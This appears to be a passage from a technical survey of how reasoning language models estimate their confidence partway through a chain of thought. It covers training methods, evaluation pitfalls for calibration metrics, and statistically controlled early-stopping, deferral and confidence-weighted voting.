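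### What the shaping achieved

The largest gain came on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With four numbers up to 30 and targets up to 100, accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 19.1% with ordinary GRPO to 61.1%. On an easier version, it rose from 79.2% to 81.4%. The share of flawed chains fell from 93.5% to 45.5% on the hard version and from 29.0% to 23.0% on the easy one.

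The result on the hard task probably overstates what the method would usually add. The model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only 24.0% of the problems with 128 attempts each, barely more than with one attempt, so it had apparently collapsed into repeating nearly the same response. With a coefficient of 0.01 on this task, the shaping could also change an advantage by at most 0.009, when advantages are typically around 1. It therefore probably acted mainly on groups in which all eight attempts failed or all succeeded, where GRPO gave no signal.

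Part of the gain came from partial credit for chains with wrong final answers, which can still earn a bonus if their later forced answers are sometimes correct. When Gai and colleagues applied the shaping only to chains with correct final answers, the improvement on hard Countdown was 24 points instead of 42. They attribute the 24 points to the penalty for premature confidence, but the same rule also gives extra weight to correct answers on problems the model can't solve without thinking, which might explain some of the improvement.

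| Model and test | Ordinary GRPO | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, science questions, one attempt | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, science questions, one attempt | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, science questions, one attempt | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 500 hard mathematics problems, one attempt | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025, any of 64 attempts correct | 36.7% | 43.3% |
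| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, HMMT 2025, any of 64 attempts correct | 10.0% | 16.7% |

The improvement on the 500 mathematics problems is modest, but the sample is reasonably large. AIME and HMMT, another competition, have 30 problems each, so each improvement amounts to two more problems solved. Gai and colleagues also used HMMT to choose the checkpoint for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which biases its HMMT result upward.

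In a further test, they added misleading hints to mathematics questions and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned them. The share of chains that mentioned the hint rose from 15.2% to 22.2% on AIME and from 5.4% to 8.2% on GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K. None of these experiments measured calibration.

### When early confidence is justified

Confidence at the start of a chain is a fault only if the early answers are wrong more often than the confidence implies. When a model recalls a fact immediately, the answers it is forced to give are correct from the first truncation point, and a calibrated probe should output nearly 1 there. Measuring agreement with the model's own final answer can't distinguish this case from a model stubbornly keeping its first answer, because agreement stays flat in both. Gai and colleagues found that larger models showed more premature confidence on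 chemistry questions, even before reinforcement learning and when only correct answers were counted. This may be because larger models know more of the answers in advance.

The training measure is similarly ambiguous, because a chain that is correct throughout and one that is wrong throughout both get a bonus of zero. On hard Countdown, the average bonus under ordinary GRPO was only 0.018. Gai and colleagues interpret this as premature confidence, but a model with 19.1% accuracy will average near zero mainly because most of its answers are wrong. Dividing the average bonus by accuracy gives a rough figure per correct answer. That figure rose from 0.09 to 0.49 on the hard version and from 0.35 to 0.55 on the easy one, so the shape of successful chains did seem to change.

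Because the weights add up to zero, the method doesn't penalise a chain for being right from beginning to end, but it rewards such a chain less than one that temporarily loses the answer. On an easy question, shares of 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 earn a bonus of 0.4, while six shares of 1 earn nothing. If all eight attempts are correct, GRPO gives no signal of its own, and the shaping would favour the chain that became confused early and recovered. The cut at 0% contains only the question, so it can't distinguish between attempts.

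Gai and colleagues avoid much of this problem in mathematics by training only on problems that the starting model solves less than 40% of the time, but they didn't filter the science questions. After ordinary GRPO, the average score on the science questions was between −0.03 and +0.03 with accuracy around 70%, which suggests that forced answers were about as accurate at the start of a chain as at the end. Shaping improved accuracy on these questions too, so the incentive to delay didn't visibly reduce it.

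A Brier reward at every cut trains confidence better on easy questions. A confidence of 1 at the first cut receives no penalty if all four forced answers are correct, and the largest penalty if all four are wrong.

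## Testing whether the confidence can be trusted

A predictor can fit its training labels well and still mislead people, because they will use it on other problems and perhaps on a model that has changed. A fair test has five steps:

1. Set aside whole problems, with all their chains and prefixes. Don't use them to train the predictor, choose its settings or pick the checkpoint to report.
2. Measure at each truncation point separately.
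3. Report ECE together with the Brier score and AUROC, since a confidence that never varies can have a low ECE.
4. Put intervals on the results by resampling problems.
5. Repeat the test on new subjects, and again after any further training of the model.

Published tests rarely include every step. Wang and colleagues plot ECE at a range of token budgets and test on new subjects, but their tables contain no Brier scores, AUROC or intervals.

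### What pooling hides

Expected calibration error (ECE) can be 0 on a pooled test set even when the predictor is miscalibrated at every prefix length. Suppose a predictor outputs 0.5 for every prefix, and the test contains equal numbers of prefixes cut at 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. If forced answers are correct 30% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 70% of the time at 8,000, pooled accuracy is 50% and pooled ECE is 0. But ECE is 0.2 at each cut, because the predictor is overconfident at 1,000 tokens and underconfident at 8,000. A system that stops at a confidence of 0.5 would stop every chain at 1,000 tokens and be right 30% of the time.

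With the same bins, pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is never higher than the weighted average of the ECEs at the separate cuts, so pooling can hide miscalibration.

Pooling can also inflate AUROC. Compare the constant predictor with one that only counts tokens, and outputs 0.3 at 1,000 tokens and 0.7 at 8,000:

| Predictor | Pooled ECE | ECE at each cut | Brier score | Pooled AUROC | AUROC at each cut |
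|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Token counter | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The token counter has a respectable pooled AUROC, but it can't tell a good chain from a bad one at the same cut.

Even at a single cut, including finished chains can hide calibration errors on the unfinished ones. Suppose 60% of chains have finished by 8,000 tokens, with 90% accuracy. The other 40% are still running and have an answerability of 0.4. Overall accuracy is 70%, so a predictor that outputs 0.7 for every chain has an ECE of 0. But its confidence is 0.3 too high for the running chains, the only ones the system still has to decide about. The test should therefore report finished and unfinished chains separately.

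### Noise in the test labels

If the test labels are shares of $K$ forced answers, their sampling noise counts against even a perfect predictor. For a prefix with answerability $p$ and a confidence of $C$, the expected squared error against the label $Y$ is

$$E[(C-Y)^2] = (C-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{K}.$$

Only the first term measures the predictor's error. If answerability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second term averages 0.167 with one forced answer per prefix and 0.042 with four. The same predictor therefore seems to improve when the researcher samples more answers, so scores from studies with different values of $K$ aren't comparable.

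There are two easy remedies. One is to score every forced answer separately as 0 or 1, which gives the ordinary Brier score. The other is to subtract the average of $Y(1-Y)/(K-1)$, an unbiased estimate of the noise term. In the example chain, with labels of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, this estimate averages 0.031. The probe that output 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90 had a mean squared distance from the labels of only 0.011, so four prefixes are far too few to show that the probe has any error.

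Sampling noise inflates ECE, because ECE takes absolute values and noise in one bin can't cancel noise in another. In a bin of ten prefixes that all have an answerability of 0.5, with four forced answers each, a perfect predictor would still show an average gap of about 0.06 between its confidence and the measured answerability. To estimate how much of a measured ECE is noise, one can treat the predictor's confidences as the true answerabilities, simulate $K$ answers for each prefix, and compute ECE on the simulated labels. If the measured ECE is no higher than the simulated one, it isn't evidence of miscalibration.

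Prefixes should also be grouped by confidence, not by label, before comparing the averages. If answerability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, prefixes that get four correct answers out of four have an average answerability of 0.83, and those that get none have 0.17. Grouping by label would therefore make a perfect predictor look underconfident on the first group and overconfident on the second.

AUROC has a ceiling for the same reason. Even a predictor that outputs every answerability exactly can't determine which of the sampled answers will be correct. If answerability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that predictor's AUROC against individual forced answers is 0.83, so a score of 0.80 may be close to the best possible.

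### Intervals from resampled problems

The 95% interval for the score is the range containing the middle 95% of scores from a thousand resampled tests. Each resampled test has as many problems as the original, drawn at random with replacement, and keeps all the chains and cuts of each problem drawn. Resampling individual prefixes instead would treat near-copies as independent evidence.

In the AIME results of Wang and colleagues, the standard error of accuracy from sampling noise alone was up to 1.6 percentage points. If the model's success rate is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the 30 problems, the standard error from the choice of problems is 5.4 points, more than three times as large.

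Researchers comparing two predictors should score both on the same resampled problems and report a confidence interval for the difference between the scores. This also helps with ECE, which tends to come out too high on resampled data because resampling adds noise.

### New subjects and further training

Calibration gains in mathematics may not carry over. When Wang and colleagues repeated RLCM on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ECE on AIME 2025 fell from 0.169 to 0.056, but on the science questions of GPQA it went from 0.218 to 0.219. With their 7-billion-parameter model, RLCM had a lower ECE than ordinary GRPO on all three subjects outside mathematics. On two of them, however, more of the error was overconfidence:

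| Test | GRPO: ECE | GRPO: part from overconfidence | RLCM: ECE | RLCM: part from overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 0.130 | 0.004 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| Science (GPQA) | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.102 | 0.073 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.145 | 0.127 |

If acting on a wrong answer is much worse than checking a right one, GRPO's confidence could be the safer of the two on science, despite its higher ECE.

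Confidence also needs to be tested again after further training, because training can change where in the chain it is reliable. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared several kinds of training on mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, confidence became informative only once the model had committed to a line of reasoning. After on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's feedback on its own attempts, confidence was useful early in the chain, but later on higher confidence could go with lower accuracy. A predictor that passed at one cut and one stage of training might therefore fail at another.

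When a new subject has no answer key, agreement with another measure of confidence is weak evidence that the predictor is correct, because such measures often disagree with each other. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applied three of them to the same chains. For QwQ-32B on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, average confidence was 0.82 with a method that combines hidden states and token probabilities, 0.61 with token probabilities alone, and 0.70 with repeated sampling. The model got 11% of the questions right, but these methods score the steps of a chain, not the final answer, so the gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't measure miscalibration.

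A predictor with good scores may still be relying on something that only tends to accompany correct answers. Three studies from 2026 describe likely candidates: chain length, answer consistency, and the model's commitment to its answer.

### Confidence that reflects chain length

Chains that end in wrong answers tend to be longer. *U-Space* (2026) reports that on four benchmarks the median wrong chain was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, though the distributions overlapped considerably. A confidence score that correlates with chain length will therefore seem to predict correctness.

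*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested this on DeepConf, a method for choosing between finished chains. DeepConf measures how strongly the model favours its most likely next token at each position, averages this over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, and scores the chain by its lowest average. Mallappa sampled 16 chains from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for each of 200 problems from MATH-500 and 300 from GSM8K. She computed AUROC within each problem, using only chains that reached an answer, so neither problem difficulty nor the token limit could affect the result.

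To remove the effect of length, she subtracted each problem's average from both the score and the logarithm of the chain's length. She then fitted a line to predict the score from the length and computed AUROC from the residuals.

| Ranking | MATH-500 AUROC | GSM8K AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

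Without length, DeepConf did no better than chance. Resampling the problems gave intervals of 0.372 to 0.607 on MATH-500 and 0.463 to 0.575 on GSM8K. The intervals are wide because only 31 MATH-500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both correct and wrong answers, so a small remaining signal is possible.

Part of the cause is that token confidence drifts slowly up and down, so a longer chain has more chances to drift low. In MATH-500 chains of at least 6,144 tokens, the lowest average fell by 0.74 as the prefix grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens of the same chains, which removes the slow drift, the lowest average fell by only 0.15.

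A probe trained on truncated chains doesn't take a minimum, so it avoids this fault. But answerability usually rises along the chain, and the hidden states may encode how far along the chain is, so the probe could learn to track token count instead of answerability. Evaluating the probe separately at each cut detects this, because all the unfinished prefixes at a cut have the same length. A second control is to compare the probe with a baseline given only the token count and whether the chain has finished.

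*U-Space* also lengthens the reasoning without adding anything that should change the model's certainty, then checks whether the uncertainty score changes. A similar control could test a probe by adding neutral text to a prefix, sampling new forced answers, and checking whether the probe's confidence changes when the label doesn't.

Mallappa's study can't show how a trained probe would behave, because it tested a fixed formula on finished chains from one small model. It also doesn't show that confidence should be independent of length. A chain may be long because the problem is hard for the model, and a good estimate should use that information. But length transfers poorly between benchmarks. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length predicted correctness on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 for eight models, but the AUROC fell by 0.079 to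 0.220 on benchmarks it had not been fitted to.

### Confidence that reflects consistency

A predictor trained on labels from an answer key should learn to distinguish consistency from accuracy, but what it learns may not apply to new subjects.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, fine-tuned ten language models, each with a linear probe, to predict how much probability they would give to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. The models predicted this before answering and without a chain of thought, so the target was in effect answerability at zero tokens. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test set contained only categories left out of training. On this test set, the trained confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the untrained models stated in words.

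Yax and colleagues then asked whether the trained confidence was closer to accuracy or to consistency. For a question with $M$ options, they define consistency as

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options. If a model gives a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

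On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency, by 0.27 on average. On science and medicine, it correlated more strongly with consistency, by 0.12. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on medical questions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The confidence never fell below 0.25, the level of a random guess, although the model's accuracy was far lower on many questions where it reliably picked the same wrong option.

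Distance from the training data seems to explain this difference. The held-out arithmetic questions closely resembled those in training, but the held-out medical questions came from different specialties. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science and medicine, their confidence also switched to tracking consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the closer confidence was to consistency (a correlation of 0.49).

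The confidence can still be useful, and even calibrated. If 80% of a model's highly consistent answers are correct, a predictor that gives them all a confidence of 0.8 is calibrated, though it doesn't separate the correct ones from the wrong ones. The same predictor would be overconfident on a subject where only 50% of such answers are correct.

This problem could directly affect truncation-based training, which also trains a predictor on the probability of a correct answer, often using only mathematics problems. ConfSFT, the method from *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, is at greater risk because its labels measure the probability the model assigns to its own answer, so they would reward consistency even on the training problems.

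The forced answers collected for the test can also be used for a control. Among prefixes whose forced answers all agree, the control measures the confidence's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. On a new subject, an AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the confidence adds no information beyond agreement. Four answers per prefix are too few for this control, because a wrong answer with a probability of 0.7 would be given all four times in 24% of cases. With 16 answers, all would be that wrong answer in only 0.3% of cases.

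The study can't show whether a chain of thought would help. Written steps and checks might let a predictor detect a consistent error even on an unfamiliar subject. Yax and colleagues also used only small models, compressed to 4 bits. Their fine-tuning left the models unable to answer questions, whereas RLCM's probe doesn't change the model's answers.

### Confidence that reflects commitment

Stated confidence may also express how ready a model is to stand by its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four ordinary models and four reasoning models, using three separate requests for each question. The model first answered the question, then rated its confidence in the answer. In the third request, it saw its answer, along with its chain of thought if it had one, and chose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't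 know". The first two requests didn't mention this choice.

Kumaran computed one AUROC for how well confidence predicted the choice and another for how well it predicted correctness. The four reasoning models each took four benchmarks, and the AUROC was higher for choice than for correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations. The median difference was 0.16.

This difference alone proves little, because even perfectly calibrated confidence can produce it. Suppose a model's confidence always equals its chance of being right, its confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever its confidence passes a threshold. Confidence then predicts whether the model answers with an AUROC of 1, but predicts whether it is correct with an AUROC of only 0.83, a difference of 0.17.

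Kumaran recognises this ambiguity and offers a stronger test. For the ordinary models, he removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). So part of these models' stated confidence seems to relate to which answer they choose rather than whether it is correct.

The evidence is weaker for reasoning models. Token probabilities were available in only seven of the 16 combinations, and in four of these they predicted correctness worse than stated confidence did, so they are a poor standard for separating the two components. On some benchmarks, Kumaran measured them by forcing an answer after 95% of the chain. On a hard set of graduate-level questions, answers forced at that point were barely informative (AUROC about 0.52) because the models often hadn't settled on an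 answer, so he measured them at the end of the chain instead.

He also trained linear probes on the hidden state of Gemma 4 31B from just after it answered with thinking turned off. A probe predicting the later choice reached an AUROC of 0.94, while one predicting correctness reached only 0.66.

A predictor trained on truncated chains is trained to predict correctness, but it could still use commitment as a shortcut, because the hidden states represent commitment strongly and the models abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones. The Gemma result is mildly reassuring because the weights of the correctness and choice probes pointed in almost unrelated directions (a cosine similarity of −0.01), so the correctness probe had not simply learned to predict the choice. ConfSFT's score again looks more vulnerable, since it was more closely related to the model's eventual answer than to the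 correct one.

For finished answers, the control is to ask the model whether it would give each answer or abstain, then compute the confidence's AUROC for correctness on only the answers it would give. If this is near 0.5, the confidence adds no information about correctness beyond the model's choice to answer. Partway through a chain, a forced answer that already matches the chain's final answer can be treated as a sign of commitment. The control is then to compare confidence at these matching prefixes between chains that end correctly and chains that end wrongly. If it rises equally in both, the predictor is detecting that the model has settled on an answer, whether or not that answer is right.

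Kumaran's experiments used the models' stated confidence without training it to match correctness, so they can't show whether training on forced answers would weaken the link between stated confidence and commitment. The probes are more similar to the truncation procedure, but they read the hidden state after short answers to factual multiple-choice questions, and each answer had a hard label.

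## Using the confidence to stop, vote or defer

The simplest use of confidence is to stop thinking once it is high enough. If $C_t$ is the confidence at check $t$ and $\lambda$ is the threshold, the system stops at

$$\tau = \min\{t : C_t \ge \lambda\}$$

and returns a forced answer. If no check reaches the threshold, the chain runs to its end. In the example chain, suppose the probe outputs 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90 at the four cuts. A threshold of 0.5 stops the chain at 3,000 tokens, where three of four forced answers were correct. A threshold of 0.8 lets it run to 4,000 and saves nothing.

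A threshold of 0.9 doesn't guarantee 90% accuracy, even if the predictor is calibrated over all prefixes, because the system returns answers only from the first check in each chain that reaches the threshold. Suppose half the prefixes with a confidence of 0.9 are the first in their chains to reach it and have an answerability of 0.8, while the other half come later and have an answerability of 1. The predictor is calibrated at 0.9, but the system is right 80% of the time. A brief overestimate can end a chain, and more frequent checks make one more likely. The operator therefore has to run the whole rule on held-out questions and count its errors.

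The lowest threshold with an acceptable error rate on those questions may have achieved that rate by chance. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conformal Thinking* with Qwen3-8B on AIME problems. In each of 40 random splits, they chose the threshold on 50 problems and measured the error on the rest. Thresholds chosen by their raw error rate often exceeded the permitted error, but the error stayed within the limit when the researchers added a margin for the small sample.

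### Learn-then-Test

Learn-then-Test is a statistical method for choosing such a threshold. It requires a definition of error, and *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* provides a useful one, counting a question as lost if the model answers it wrongly when stopped but would have answered it correctly after its full chain. The share of lost questions is at least as large as the fall in accuracy, because stopping can also save a correct answer that the model would have abandoned. Letting every chain finish loses no questions, so a safe option always exists.

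Suppose an operator has 100 held-out questions, wants to lose at most 10% of questions, and accepts a 5% chance of choosing a threshold that loses more. For each threshold, the method asks how likely it would be to see so few losses if the true rate were 10%. With $k$ losses, this p-value is

$$P(\text{Binomial}(100,\ 0.10) \le k).$$

The method starts with the strictest threshold and ends at the first p-value above 0.05.

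| Threshold | Questions lost | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.0003 | Accept |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.002 | Accept |
| 0.85 | 4 | 0.024 | Accept |
| 0.80 | 7 | 0.206 | Reject and end |
| 0.75 | 9 | – | Not tested |

The operator would use a threshold of 0.85. Choosing by the raw error rate would give 0.75, which lost only 9% of the sample. But a threshold with a true loss rate of 12% would lose ten or fewer questions in 33% of samples of this size. The test requires four or fewer losses, which such a threshold would have in only 0.5% of samples.

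The fixed order makes it safe to test many thresholds on the same questions, because the method cannot accept any unsafe threshold without first accepting the strictest unsafe one. The chance of that is at most 5%.

Strict targets need more data. With a 5% target, a perfect record on 50 questions isn't enough, because a rule that loses 5% of questions would still show no losses 7.7% of the time, which is above the 5% error allowance. The minimum is 59 questions. One test in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* used 99 calibration questions and considered two types of rule, which halved the error allowance for each. A single loss, with a p-value of 0.039, was then too many, and the saving fell from 19.2% of tokens to 7.6%.

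### The fixed token limit as a baseline

A stopping rule should save more than cutting every chain at the same length. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* compared the two across 15 combinations of model and task, allowing each to lose at most 5% of questions. Rules that used a single signal, such as token confidence or agreement between successive answers, saved less than a fixed cutoff in 13 of them. A signal that is sometimes high for a wrong answer needs a very high threshold to stay within the 5% limit, so few chains reach it early.

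A small classifier that combined several signals did better, but its average saving was only 22.7%, compared with 20.5% for the fixed limit. On mathematics with two Qwen3 models, it saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more than the limit. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, it saved 4.4 to 14.3 points less. The models got 18–41% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong even after full reasoning. A fixed limit shortens the reasoning on those questions without lowering accuracy, whereas a confidence rule may not stop it early because the model's confidence may never get high enough.

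The training label matters here too. The classifier learned to predict whether stopping was safe, and stopping counts as safe whenever the full chain would end in a wrong answer. When the researchers instead trained it to predict whether the current answer was correct, it fell 11.3 to 22.6 points behind the fixed limit on MMLU-Pro. A predictor of answerability has the same weakness, because its output stays low on a question the model can't answer, so the chain keeps running.

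It does need less computation if it is a probe, because it requires a forced answer only when it stops. A rule that reads forced answers must request one at every check. These requests add little work if the software stores the model's computations. If the service charges for rereading the prefix, the classifier's lead on Qwen3 mathematics disappears once a reread token costs about 3–8% as much as a written one.

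### Giving up as well as stopping

*Conformal Thinking* deals with hopeless questions by adding a lower threshold. The system returns an answer when confidence reaches the upper threshold and gives up when it falls to the lower one. A constant lower threshold would work badly, since confidence is normally low at the start of a chain. The lower threshold therefore rises with the number of tokens written, $\omega$:

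$$\lambda_-(\omega) = l + \frac{u-l}{1+e^{-c(\omega - sB)}}.$$

Here $B$ is the token limit, $l$ and $u$ are the lowest and highest values, $c$ controls the steepness, and $s$ sets the midpoint as a share of the limit. The table uses $B = 8{,}000$, $l = 0$, $u = 0.8$, $c = 0.001$ and $s = 0.5$, with an upper threshold of 0.8.

| Tokens of thinking | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
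| Lower threshold | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Example chain | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90: answer |
| Chain that makes no progress | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20: give up | – |

The second chain ends 5,000 tokens before the limit. A system can then return "I don't know" or pass the question to a person or a stronger model.

The two thresholds have separate error limits. Stopping at the upper threshold has a loss of 1 if the answer is wrong. Giving up has a loss equal to the share of current and later checks at which a forced answer would have been correct. If the forced answer would have been wrong at the first nine of ten such checks and right at the last, the loss is only 0.1, even though full reasoning would have solved the problem. Limiting this loss therefore doesn't limit the number of solvable questions the system abandons. It would be better to base the decision to give up on continuation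 success than on answerability.

The benefit depends on how many questions the model can't solve. Wang, Suresh and colleagues mixed AIME and GPQA problems in different proportions. When three-quarters were solvable, the upper threshold provided most of the savings. When half or more were unsolvable, many chains never reached the upper threshold and ran to the limit. In those mixes, adding the lower threshold saved tokens at similar accuracy.

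They also let the procedure select from several confidence signals. For Qwen3-8B on AIME, it consistently selected a probe. The probe's training data came from AIME 1983–2024 and the evaluation data from AIME 1983–2025, so the probe may have done well partly because it was trained on some of the evaluation problems.

### What the guarantee covers

Learn-then-Test limits the average loss over new questions drawn from the same distribution as the calibration questions. The 95% is the probability of drawing a calibration sample for which that limit holds. The guarantee doesn't apply to each question or subject separately, so a rule could have an average loss of 2% on algebra questions and 30% on geometry questions and still meet a 10% target overall.

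The guarantee holds even if the confidence isn't calibrated. If the confidence is useless, the method accepts only thresholds that rarely stop a chain early, or no threshold at all. Better confidence saves more computation without changing the guarantee.

A change in the questions can break the guarantee. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, rules calibrated on one benchmark and used on another exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 pairs. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought every pair back under the target. In *Conformal Thinking*, moving from short chains to long ones was a particular problem for the lower threshold, whose schedule depends on length. Further training of the model also requires new calibration data.

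*Conformal Thinking* itself gives a weaker guarantee than the binomial test. Its loss for giving up can be a fraction, so it adds a margin to the measured average instead:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration questions and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. For 50 questions and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 17 percentage points, so no threshold could meet a 10% target. The formula covers one candidate chosen in advance. The researchers searched over several signals and many thresholds without the larger margin that they recommend for such a search. Their measured errors were within the limits, but the theory doesn't fully cover the procedure they ran.

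Giving up can also change the error rate among the remaining answers. Suppose 80 answers are right and 20 are wrong. If the lower threshold removes 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, the error rate falls from 20% to 14%. If it removes 10% of the wrong ones and 40% of the right ones, the rate rises to 27%.

### Thought Calibration and RLCM

Wu and colleagues applied Learn-then-Test to linear probes trained on the average hidden state of each section of a chain. One probe predicted whether a forced answer would be correct, and a second predicted whether it would match the answer at the end of the full chain. A third method combined two predictions to stop the chain when a section contained an attempted answer but nothing new. For all three methods, they averaged the outputs over ten sections to reduce noise.

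In one chain, the model first reached the correct answer in section 38 of 48, and the consistency probe's output rose to 0.72. The output fell to 0.48 as the model checked its work, then rose to 0.99 in section 41. Stopping when the output passed 0.7 would have saved ten sections, and waiting until it passed 0.9 would have saved seven.

They trained the probes on 500 questions from s1K-1.1, a set of hard mathematics and science questions, and used another 450 for calibration and 50 for testing. On the test questions, the probes cut thinking tokens by more than half with each of three models, and by up to 60%, without a visible loss of accuracy. But with only 50 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about 6.5 percentage points, so the test could miss a moderate loss.

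On AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500, which were not used for training or calibration, the savings were at most 20%. On MATH-500, the probes only matched a fixed token limit. The consistency probe generally stayed within its permitted error, but the correctness probe was overconfident and exceeded its limit on both new and familiar questions.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to questions that the model never solves. If the permitted error is the share of wrong answers, the model may exceed it even when every chain finishes. The consistency probe avoids the problem because a finished chain always agrees with itself. Counting lost questions also avoids it, and we can still use an answer key. A consistency probe can save tokens by stopping on a wrong answer that the model wouldn't change, but its output shouldn't be presented to users as the chance that the answer is right.

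The guarantee is also weak at the looser settings. Wu and colleagues use one number for both the permitted error and the accepted chance of exceeding it, and they tried values from 0.05 to 0.5. At 0.5, the rule guarantees only a 50% chance that the error is below 50%.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues tested whether RLCM's confidence makes risk control more efficient. They used Learn-then-Test with upper and lower thresholds on problems from AMC, an American school mathematics competition. RLCM, ordinary GRPO and RLCR all met their accuracy targets. RLCM's accuracy stayed closest to the target, and it used substantially fewer tokens than GRPO at similar targets. GRPO's rule was too cautious and used extra tokens to reach accuracy above the target. RLCR's curve had flat steps because its stated confidence took only a few values, so many thresholds had the same effect.

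RLCM's advantage over GRPO may come from confidence that is more useful earlier in the chain, where a stopping rule uses it. Better calibration of finished answers probably doesn't explain the advantage, because on AMC the ECE of those answers was higher for RLCM (0.070) than for GRPO (0.045).

### Stopping on raw token confidence

DEER, an early-stopping method, needs no trained predictor. It prompts the model for a trial answer at turning points in the chain and stops when the model gives that answer's tokens a high enough probability. This may work in mathematics, because Hosseini and colleagues found on AIME 2024 that further thinking improved accuracy little, on average, once token confidence was high. Nemotron wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens after first reaching a confidence of 0.95.

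They also tested DEER on four models as a comparison for ConfSFT, which shortens chains without a stopping rule. The results on two sets of programming problems were poor:

| Model | LiveCodeBench accuracy | Change in tokens | HumanEval accuracy | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.2% → 17.4% | −85.3% | 89.7% → 47.1% | −85.8% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 42.1% → 31.3% | −29.3% | 93.2% → 82.9% | −13.8% |
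| Qwen3-4B | 46.8% → 25.8% | −30.6% | 93.3% → 50.8% | −78.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.5% → 51.1% | −4.2% | 95.9% → 90.6% | −9.2% |

Nemotron lost much less accuracy in mathematics than in code, falling from 42.5% to 39.8% on AIME 2025 with 20% fewer tokens. But large losses also occurred in mathematics, where Qwen's accuracy on the same benchmark fell from 59.2% to 40.4%.

Code may be especially difficult because token confidence is averaged over the whole answer. Suppose a program has 200 tokens, of which 195 are routine and have a probability of 0.99. The other five determine the algorithm and have a probability of 0.3 each. The routine tokens raise the geometric mean to 0.96, although the chance of generating that exact program again is about 0.03%. Scoring only the first few tokens may show only that the model can begin a program. Neither score measures whether the program will pass its tests.

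Testing the threshold on held-out programming problems would have exposed the fault. Nemotron's accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell by 26.8 percentage points, so DEER turned correct answers into wrong ones on at least that share of the questions, and Learn-then-Test with a 10% target would almost certainly have rejected the threshold. Learn-then-Test couldn't have made the signal more informative, but training a predictor on the test results of programs written from truncated chains might.

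### Weighted voting and deferral

Confidence can also help to combine several complete attempts at a question. Majority voting picks the most common answer. Confidence-weighted voting adds up the confidence behind each answer and picks the largest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} c_i.$$

Suppose five attempts give these results:

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
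| Answer | 12 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Confidence | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The majority answer is 12, with three votes to two. The weighted vote picks 15, by 1.60 to 0.75.

Weighted voting relies on differences in confidence between attempts at the same question. If the predictor's confidence reflects only the question's difficulty, all five attempts get nearly the same confidence and the result is the same as a majority vote. Halving every confidence wouldn't change the winning answer, so a badly calibrated predictor can still produce good weights for voting.

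Wang, Zuo and colleagues compared the two kinds of vote, averaging accuracy across their benchmarks:

| Method | One attempt | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCM | 0.627 | 0.733 | 0.748 |
| GRPO | 0.629 | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| RLCR | 0.589 | 0.683 | 0.675 |

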